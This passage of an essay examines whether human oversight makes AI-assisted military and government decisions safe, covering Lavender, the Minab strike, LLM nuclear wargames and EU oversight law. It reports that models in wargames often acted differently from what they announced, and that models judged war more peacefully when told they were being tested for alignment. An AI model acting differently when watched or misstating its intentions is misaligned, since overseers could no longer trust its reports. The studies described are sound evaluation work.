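The comparison shows that the same technology can leave people with very different jobs, which helps explain why "human in the loop" is a poor guide to safety. A Patriot operator who confirmed an attack and an AEGIS captain who ordered one were both in the loop, but the operator's organisation had taught its people to trust the machine, while the captain's wanted them to decide for themselves.

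It's harder to tell from this which approach is safer, because there are only a few disasters on each side and the services had different tasks. A ballistic missile leaves less time for discussion than an aircraft does, which is one reason the Army gave for its default. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may partly reflect lessons from that case rather than the practice that led to it.

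People can distrust a machine and still act without caution. The manual told sailors who got no friendly signal to have as many aircraft as possible investigate, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. A sailor who followed this advice would doubt the equipment and still end up firing. Training people to question a system helps only if they have another way to find out the truth and a safe option when they can't.

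### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli military program that draws on intelligence about people in Gaza. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an investigation that the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024, with six anonymous intelligence officers as its sources. They described events in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023:

- The software rated how likely people were to belong to Hamas or another armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.
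- The army had checked a sample and found that the software was right about 90% of the time, and officers then generally accepted its lists.
- One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to make sure that the person was a man.

Keating describes the officers in these reports as a "rubber stamp". If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no such connection, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking whether a target was male would catch cases in which the software had marked a woman, but not those in which it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or had taken over his old phone. The software alone would therefore have produced nearly the same list of targets.

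The army disputed this account and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack.

The disagreement may be partly about words, since a program that combines sources and ranks the results could be called either a database or a targeting system. Both sides could also be right about the human check, if the rules required an independent examination and some officers skipped it. Neither side has published records that would show how long analysts spent on each target, how many they rejected, and how many of the people they approved as targets turned out to be civilians.

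The sources also said that, in those weeks, the army allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians in order to kill one low-ranking militant. The army replied that it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each strike and doesn't attack when that harm would be excessive. If the sources are right, much of the harm came from policy rather than inattention. An officer who studied a target's file for an hour could have confirmed that he was a militant, applied the same limit and approved the same bombing of his family home.

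### The school in Minab

The American strike on a girls' school in Minab on February 28, 2026, was mentioned earlier as a probable case of outdated data. Several investigations have followed, but there is no settled account of what went wrong.

The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Reuters reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the small partisan outlet Crust News, relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been almost complete for months and that the defence secretary's advisers wanted to hold back its findings until after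 the November 3 elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The only official findings published so far come from independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage came neither from a stray missile nor from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US State Department rejected the report and said it gave the findings no credibility. The report is not legally binding.

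If the experts are right that someone aimed at the building, the fault lay in choosing the target. That fits the press accounts, in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But most of these officials are anonymous, and the UN finding doesn't establish who or what put the school on the target list.

Counts of the dead also differ. Defense One's figure, used earlier, was 175. O'Connor gives 156, of whom 120 were children. The UN experts counted at least 178 civilian deaths in Minab and one other strike, 22 of them at the other site, which leaves at least 156 at the school. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, while Middle East Eye quotes a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry saying all 168 were children. AP notes that there has been no final count. These differences do not affect the argument about oversight.

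The role of Palantir's Maven targeting software is disputed. The company says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. US forces' heavy reliance on Maven that day, which critics point to, is weak evidence on its own. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary that draws on Reuters, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It would therefore have been involved in nearly any mistaken strike, whether or not it contributed to the mistake.

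There are at least three ways in which it could have contributed:

1. Maven passed on an outdated record that any other process would also have used.
2. The record was wrong, but the speed of the campaign left nobody enough time to notice. Recent images might have shown a playground or a separate entrance.
3. The software made the target look more certain or more important than the evidence justified, and people believed it.

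Palantir's denial is compatible with the first two explanations, since software can work as its makers intended and still help people make a mistake faster. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers wanted, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The Pentagon's investigators could probably tell the explanations apart, but they would need to know when someone last checked the record, who looked at the target before the strike and for how long, and whether anyone had objected.

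The reports of ignored warnings, if true, would matter most, because they would mean that somebody noticed a problem but lacked the power to stop the strike. The officials who objected to Robodebt were similarly unable to stop that scheme. In the case of the strike, a more attentive approver would have helped only if the warning had reached that person.

Whatever the explanation, software acting alone on the same record would presumably have chosen the same target. People could have prevented the strike only by consulting information outside the record. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that before AI, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards, so militaries never learn whether their tools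 are helping.

A second problem is that officers who approve targets one at a time can each make a sound decision in a war that leaves both sides worse off. US forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and by July their commander had reportedly warned Washington that the target list was nearly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. Whether to continue the war is a separate decision, and human leaders were making it throughout.

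### A Chinese ship and a false report

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false because of an AI chatbot's error. CNN revealed the incident that September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), based on four anonymous sources. No official inquiry has confirmed their account, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

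Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
2. The analyst accepted this, and used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report.
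3. The report circulated within the military, where its familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
4. Officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

People were involved at every step. The analyst could have stopped the error at the start but instead made it more persuasive, and the people who read the report passed it on. Each of them may have assumed somebody else had checked it. The officials who stopped the operation checked the original intelligence, much as officers at NORAD had checked with the radar stations in 1979. Ten more people reading only the finished report would probably have added very little protection.

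If no people had been involved and the software had had permission to order the boarding, nothing in this sequence would have prevented it unless another program had compared the report with its sources. But the case is also weak support for relying on human approval, because the check came when the planes were already in the air. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying or where it was going. It is also not publicly known how much time the officials had left.

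One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war," but an earlier case suggests some caution about that one person's opinion. In 1993, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it, and it waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no war. An armed boarding during a war, without China's consent, would have been considerably more dangerous, though it still might not have led to fighting.

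The Yinhe incident also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what the assessment is based on. In 2026, one analyst could produce a polished report without a colleague reading the sources. According to Schuler, the military had no single standard for verifying information from AI.

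It isn't clear why the officials looked again. The obvious explanation is that a plan to board a Chinese ship over nuclear cargo was alarming enough to attract senior people's attention. If so, a less alarming mistake might not have been caught. A false report about a truck or a warehouse in Iran could have led to a routine strike that destroyed the evidence of the error, leaving journalists no near miss to report.

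## Simulated crises and experiments on automated threats

No language model has run a real nuclear crisis, so researchers who want to know whether models would make worse decisions than people have to simulate one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games over 329 turns, and no human took part.

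### A ladder with 30 rungs

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. The two states were fighting over territory, and a turn went as follows:

1. Each model wrote an assessment of the crisis and of its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then separately chose what it would actually do. The two could differ.
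4. The program revealed both actions at the same time and moved the border.

The models chose from 30 actions, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were conventional, from a diplomatic protest to all-out war, and ten were nuclear, from a public warning to an attack on the enemy's capital. Once a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push its action up by one to three rungs. The opponent saw the resulting action but not that it was an accident.

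The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given rung or a higher one:

| Model | Limited nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

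The models' announcements were a poor guide to their actions, especially when the stakes rose. Claude did roughly what it had announced 84% of the time on the lowest rungs, but went further than it had announced 70% of the time on the middle rungs. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further than announced even on the lowest rungs.

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower level of escalation, which a simulated accident then raised to all-out nuclear war. A person who approved each of GPT-5.2's choices would not have prevented those two wars, because the accident came after the choice.

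### What the rules rewarded

King's College London's account of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, reports that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. That figure probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons. Payne counted a model as having used them if it reached the rung for limited use or higher, but two of the higher rungs are only threats. In one game, Claude justified threatening the enemy's cities as a way of "staying below actual nuclear use".

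The rules also rewarded escalation. Whoever chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but players scored nothing for keeping the peace. Several briefings warned that backing down would be disastrous. One told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act meant certain destruction. Another mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons, then added that "all options must be considered".

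Under those instructions, the models' refusal to make concessions is less surprising than it sounds, and human players might have refused too. The territory score was also zero-sum, so it had nothing like the bargaining range in Fearon's model. The games therefore can't show whether the models would overlook a settlement that was better for both sides.

The effect of deadlines is more informative, because it shows the same model behaving in two very different ways. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

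| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons closer to the front, and its opponents learned that they could coerce it. Someone who had watched only those games would have called it a safe adviser, but it typically ended up threatening to destroy cities when there was a deadline. Payne suspects that training had made it reluctant to escalate only up to a point, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this.

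The deadline may have been only part of the cause. The games with a time limit also included the first-strike briefing and another about the violent overthrow of the government, so these models faced greater dangers as well as less time. Payne accepts that the study can't fully separate the two effects. With only 21 games, a few different results would change the percentages considerably.

### The same questions, five times over

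*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios written by two international relations experts instead of a long game, which produced far more data. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate a crisis. The rest covered arms control, the nuclear programmes of other states, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers changed which country the model was advising, added sentences about dangers to that country, and put every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

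The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, each had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, and almost all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never recommended using them.

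This looks like the opposite of Payne's result, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Some of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would use them at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, the average length in Payne's tournament. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, since Jensen and colleagues' scenarios didn't award territory to the more aggressive side.

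Their most worrying result for anyone who might take a model's advice is that the advice often changed when the same prompt was repeated. All five answers agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asks once won't know whether another attempt would have produced a different answer. A leader who wants support for a nuclear threat can also keep asking. If a model recommends one a fifth of the time, five attempts give a two-in-three chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

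The models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. But a planner who used such a model to play North Korea in an exercise could mistake a stereotype of the country for a prediction of how it would act.

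Consistent advice isn't necessarily good. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in a crisis, yet it recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model did. Since Jensen and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, we don't know whether a panel of generals would have given consistent answers more than 43% of the time.

### People in the same crises

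Few studies have compared models with people in the same scenario. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts, then simulated the players with language models. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models were more or less aggressive depending on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or only state the team's moves. The models also failed to reproduce the differences that come from real players' backgrounds and preferences. Those models are now several generations old, and the game had no nuclear options.

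A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), covers four crises, including a wildfire and a dispute over Greenland. It gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of American students. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. In the first round, they made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random guessing would produce with three to six options for each decision.

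The models' disagreement with the students doesn't show that the models chose badly. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, and Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't measure quality. The severity of the students' choices fell in the middle of the models' range, and both students and models chose harsher actions in the second round. The models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation, with little of the adversarial reasoning that was common in Payne's games.

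People use nuclear weapons in games too. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a series of human wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, whose players included military officers and government officials. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack. These figures show that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee restraint. The rules differed from Payne's, so the figures don't show that people are more restrained than models.

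In November 2025, NATO defence attachés faced a Russian side run by AI in a simulated Arctic crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) reports that the organisers were testing whether the AI made a believable opponent and did not assess the attachés' decisions. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether machines choose worse than people. A better test, which no one has yet run, would put experienced officials in Payne's game with the same briefings, rules and deadlines.

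### What role-play can predict

Small changes to a simulation can reverse its result. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and expected the same result, but at first the players avoided war.

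Even the language of the prompt can matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game in which only one of two rival states has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models launched far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A role-play may therefore overstate how willing a model would be to recommend a real strike.

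Simulations may also make a model look more peaceful than it would be in use, if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When one added sentence told the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. Without that sentence, the chance of winning had the most influence on the scores of 17 models. With it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12.

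A simulation can still show that a model is capable of something, such as bluffing or changing suddenly under a deadline, and it can compare models under the same rules. It can't measure how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, because that depends on details nobody knows how to reproduce. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar objection to abstract scenarios. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that even a model that imitated human decisions well would not capture how odd people are. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, proposes using such games to find faults in models that will advise on real decisions, rather than to learn about war. This seems the most defensible use of them.

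### Throwing away the steering wheel

A state might want to remove the human even if machines chose no better than people. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that two states face each other over a disputed island, and that these are the results:

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
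|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A loses 10, B gains 10 |
| **A stands firm** | A gains 10, B loses 10 | Both lose 1,000 in a war |

A wants B to believe that A will stand firm, but B has good reason to doubt it. If B also stands firm, A's leader can save 990 by giving way at the last moment. The threat is hard to believe as long as a sensible person makes the final decision.

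So A hands the decision to a machine programmed never to give way, destroys the off switch, and makes sure B sees this. B will now lose 10 by giving way or 1,000 by standing firm, so B gives way. A has gained by giving up a choice, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. The tactic fails if B doesn't notice, or if B has just made the same commitment.

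This is a problem for the case for human involvement, because the veto that lets a person stop a mistaken launch also makes the threat doubtful. If A keeps an off switch, B may suspect that A will use it, but without the switch nobody can correct an error.

A state may be tempted to use the machine even when it knows the machine could fail. If there is a 0.5% chance that A's machine starts the war by mistake after B has given way, A still gains about 5 on average, while B loses about 15. A is better off with the machine than if both had given way, but the two states together are 10 worse off. A has no reason to count the half of the harm from an accident that falls on B.

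A state can make a threat work without giving up all control. Schelling also imagined two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but a climber who steps closer to the edge makes a fall more likely for both, and the other may give in. In the game above, if defying A carried a 5% chance of war, B would lose about 40 on average by standing firm and 10 by giving way. A state can create this kind of risk while keeping people involved, for example by putting missiles on a hair trigger or letting junior officers launch them.

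### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, worked in stages once someone had switched it on:

1. Sensors looked for the radiation, shaking and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders.
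3. If it could not, it assumed that the leaders were dead and passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter kept a human in the loop but moved the decision from the country's leaders to a lower-level official, who would have had little information beyond what the system supplied and no superior to consult. That official could have refused, as Petrov's superiors could have questioned a warning. But someone who believed that a nuclear attack had just killed the leadership would have been poorly placed to doubt the system.

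Perimeter also fits Schelling's logic badly, because Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, and a threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. It makes more sense as a way to ensure retaliation. It may also have reduced the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, because leaders would know that their forces would strike back even if they were killed. Some American writers have argued for a similar system, saying that faster and stealthier weapons could destroy the US command system before anyone could respond. This is the best argument for automating part of a nuclear response, but it depends on sensors that don't mistake an accident for an attack.

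### British voters and MPs face an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people facing a threat find it more convincing when it is automated. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everyone first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat of nuclear retaliation, which either Putin or an AI system would carry out. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

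Being explicit made a considerable difference to the public. In the first study, 35% thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56% for the explicit threats. Support for using missiles or aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. The extra effect of automation was less consistent:

| Participants | Thought nuclear use more likely if automated | More willing to give in if automated | Feared an accident more if automated |
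|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference | Yes | No significant difference |

In the 2023 version, the researchers explicitly told participants that a computer would make the final decision. They removed this statement in 2024 to make the test harder.

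MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether a person or a computer controlled the launch, compared with 34% after the vague warning. Yet their support for crossing Putin's line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of only ten or so MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance, particularly as the study tested only for differences in the predicted direction.

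The threats also caused a backlash. After an explicit threat, members of the public felt more threatened by Russia, more often wanted a significant increase in military spending, and were less supportive of nuclear disarmament. It made no significant difference whether a person or a machine would carry out the threat. Russia would therefore have gained a little more influence over one crisis but faced a better-armed opponent in the next.

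A survey is a weak substitute for a crisis because the participants had nothing to lose, and the text removed any doubt that the machine existed and was switched on, which is the doubt that would matter most in reality. But the results give a leader who already likes taking risks some reason to think that automation would work to their advantage.

### The pressure of speed

Faster weapons give cautious leaders a reason to let machines respond, too. In 1979, officers at NORAD took about six minutes to establish that an attack warning was false. If a new missile left them only five minutes, the same check would take too long, and a state that feared losing its weapons would have to let a machine respond or accept the loss. But AI could also give people more time by detecting a real launch earlier.

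Each side's precaution makes the other's more necessary. In a hypothetical example, a state that automates its response gains an advantage worth 10, at the other's expense, as long as the other still waits for a person to decide. If both automate, the advantage disappears. Each automated system also adds a 0.3% chance of an accidental war in which each side would lose 1,000, an average loss of about 3 for each side.

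| | B keeps a person | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a person** | A 0, B 0 | A −13, B +7 |
| **A automates** | A +7, B −13 | A −6, B −6 |

Whatever B does, A is better off automating, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up at −6, when both could have had 0 by keeping a person in the loop. An official who had to approve the purchase of the system could check every figure and still sign, because each government's decision is sensible by itself.

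Two automated systems may also be more dangerous together than the table shows. If one fires by mistake, the other will detect a real attack and respond as designed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Prices later recovered, but an exchange of fire that destroyed cities could not be undone.

### What an agreement could change

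In the example, an agreement to keep people in control would be worth 6 to each side, but each could gain 7 by breaking it in secret. If B would automate as soon as inspectors discovered that A had done so, A would expect to lose by cheating once the chance of discovery was above about 54%. The inspectors would have to discover the cheating before a crisis, because afterwards B might have no time to react.

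Human control over launches is difficult to verify when it depends on software. A satellite can count missile silos, but it can't tell whether a launch order needs a human signature, and a state could change the program the day after an inspection. Automation meant as a threat should be easier to police than automation meant for speed, because a state has to reveal the machine to frighten its rival but can keep it hidden if it only wants to react faster.

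States could also make automation less attractive. In the same example, if the advantage of automating fell from 10 to below 3, neither side would want to automate, even without an inspector. Putting more missiles on submarines that an enemy can't find would help, because a state that can still retaliate tomorrow doesn't have to decide in five minutes.

In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step and say that much work remains. A promise of human control does not by itself lengthen the time for a decision, and it would be kept even if a president had only two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

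## What laws, treaties and military rules require

Many existing rules, like the American and Chinese promise on nuclear weapons, require a person to take part in a decision but do not require that the person be able to tell when it is wrong. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, the knowledge and time to recognise an error, and a motive to act on it. Most rules give the overseer power to change the outcome, but very few mention time.

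### Forty-one policies on human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and manuals on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. He sorted them by what they emphasise:

| Approach | Policies | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A machine may not decide alone, or the person affected gets extra rights if it does |
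| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Staff may depart from the algorithm's recommendation |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A token gesture by a person is not enough |

All 20 in the first group are laws or proposed laws. Ten of the 14 in the second group concern American risk scores for defendants or children, including the child-welfare software in Allegheny County. None of the seven in the third group defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

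Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches expects of them. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding someone who approves everything. It also changes little in courts and welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but the decision may already have harmed them, and many won't know they can ask.

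Discretion does little good if people use it in the wrong cases. Green relies partly on his experiments with Yiling Chen and on studies of bail judges, both described earlier. He also cites police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

He is no more hopeful about "meaningful" input. In several studies, explaining an algorithm's recommendation didn't help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust it more when it was wrong. Automation bias has also persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

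Some European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. This is meant to catch rubber-stamping, but it could make decisions worse. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an agency expects its staff to override 5%. They would have to override 500, including at least 400 correct ones. Green argues that officials who trust an algorithm only if people often override it should improve it or stop using it.

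### Whether the rules make bad systems acceptable

Green's second, more serious charge is that a requirement for human oversight makes flawed algorithms look safe, so governments adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court knew that the score could be inaccurate or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with this. It also upheld the defendant's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so it has no use if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have chosen anyway.

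Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who check a system's output. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said the technology had not failed. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. If detectives checked 100 of its matches, kept all four correct ones and rejected 90% of the false ones, about 10 of the 14 remaining matches would still be false. The people who bought the system were more responsible for such errors than the detectives were.

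Some evidence suggests that a human's presence reassures the public. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones. Naoko Aoki's online experiment in Japan, published in 2021, found that people put more trust in AI that draws up nursing care plans when told that humans were still in the decision loop. The participants could not know how well those humans would check the plans. The finding fits Green's charge because an agency could gain the same trust whether its overseers were good or useless.

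The best reply to Green is that his standard is too high. An overseer who catches a fifth of the errors is unreliable but, as the earlier cost model shows, may still prevent much more harm than they cause when errors are severe. Much of his evidence comes from people predicting crime or loan default, which they do badly. It is less useful for judging whether they would notice a file that belongs to the wrong person. He acknowledges that the Allegheny staff corrected many faulty scores.

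It is also hard to know what governments would have done without these rules. The Wisconsin court might have banned COMPAS, or might have let judges follow it with fewer warnings. Australia's government removed most of the human inquiries from its Robodebt scheme and went ahead anyway, so governments don't always need a human overseer to justify automating decisions. A right to human review also lets people explain a missed deadline or a mistaken record to a person, which they may value even if it rarely changes the result.

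Green doesn't want to leave the decisions to machines either. He would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works. A law could require both human oversight and this evidence. The reply is therefore stronger against the claim that human oversight is useless than against the charge of false reassurance, which applies to any rule that requires a person without requiring evidence that the person catches errors.

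### European law on civil decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, is the best-known rule of the first kind. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

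The word "solely" left an obvious loophole in the rule, which the EU's Court of Justice partly closed on December 7, 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected this argument, which would have left her with nobody to challenge, because the lender couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made.

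The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Having a human involved at the bank therefore didn't exempt the score from Article 22.

This test comes close to the distinction between nominal and real oversight, because it depends on the person's actual influence rather than their job title. But the court gave no figure for how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. The ruling also didn't ban credit scoring, since one of the exceptions may still apply. It protects people from some decisions in which the human check is weak, but it doesn't require anyone to strengthen the check.

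Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more ambitious. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used for benefits, credit, recruitment, policing and border control. Their makers have to design them so that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
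- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover power and knowledge in more detail than any other rule discussed here. They don't set a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload, although an organisation that gave its staff one second per file would find it hard to argue that it had supported them. They also don't deal directly with motive, so someone who is fully aware of automation bias can still approve a doubtful refusal because their manager wants fewer payments.

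Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But if both compare the same two blurred photographs, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could be nearly 20%. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities, whose mistakes could lead to an arrest, on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate.

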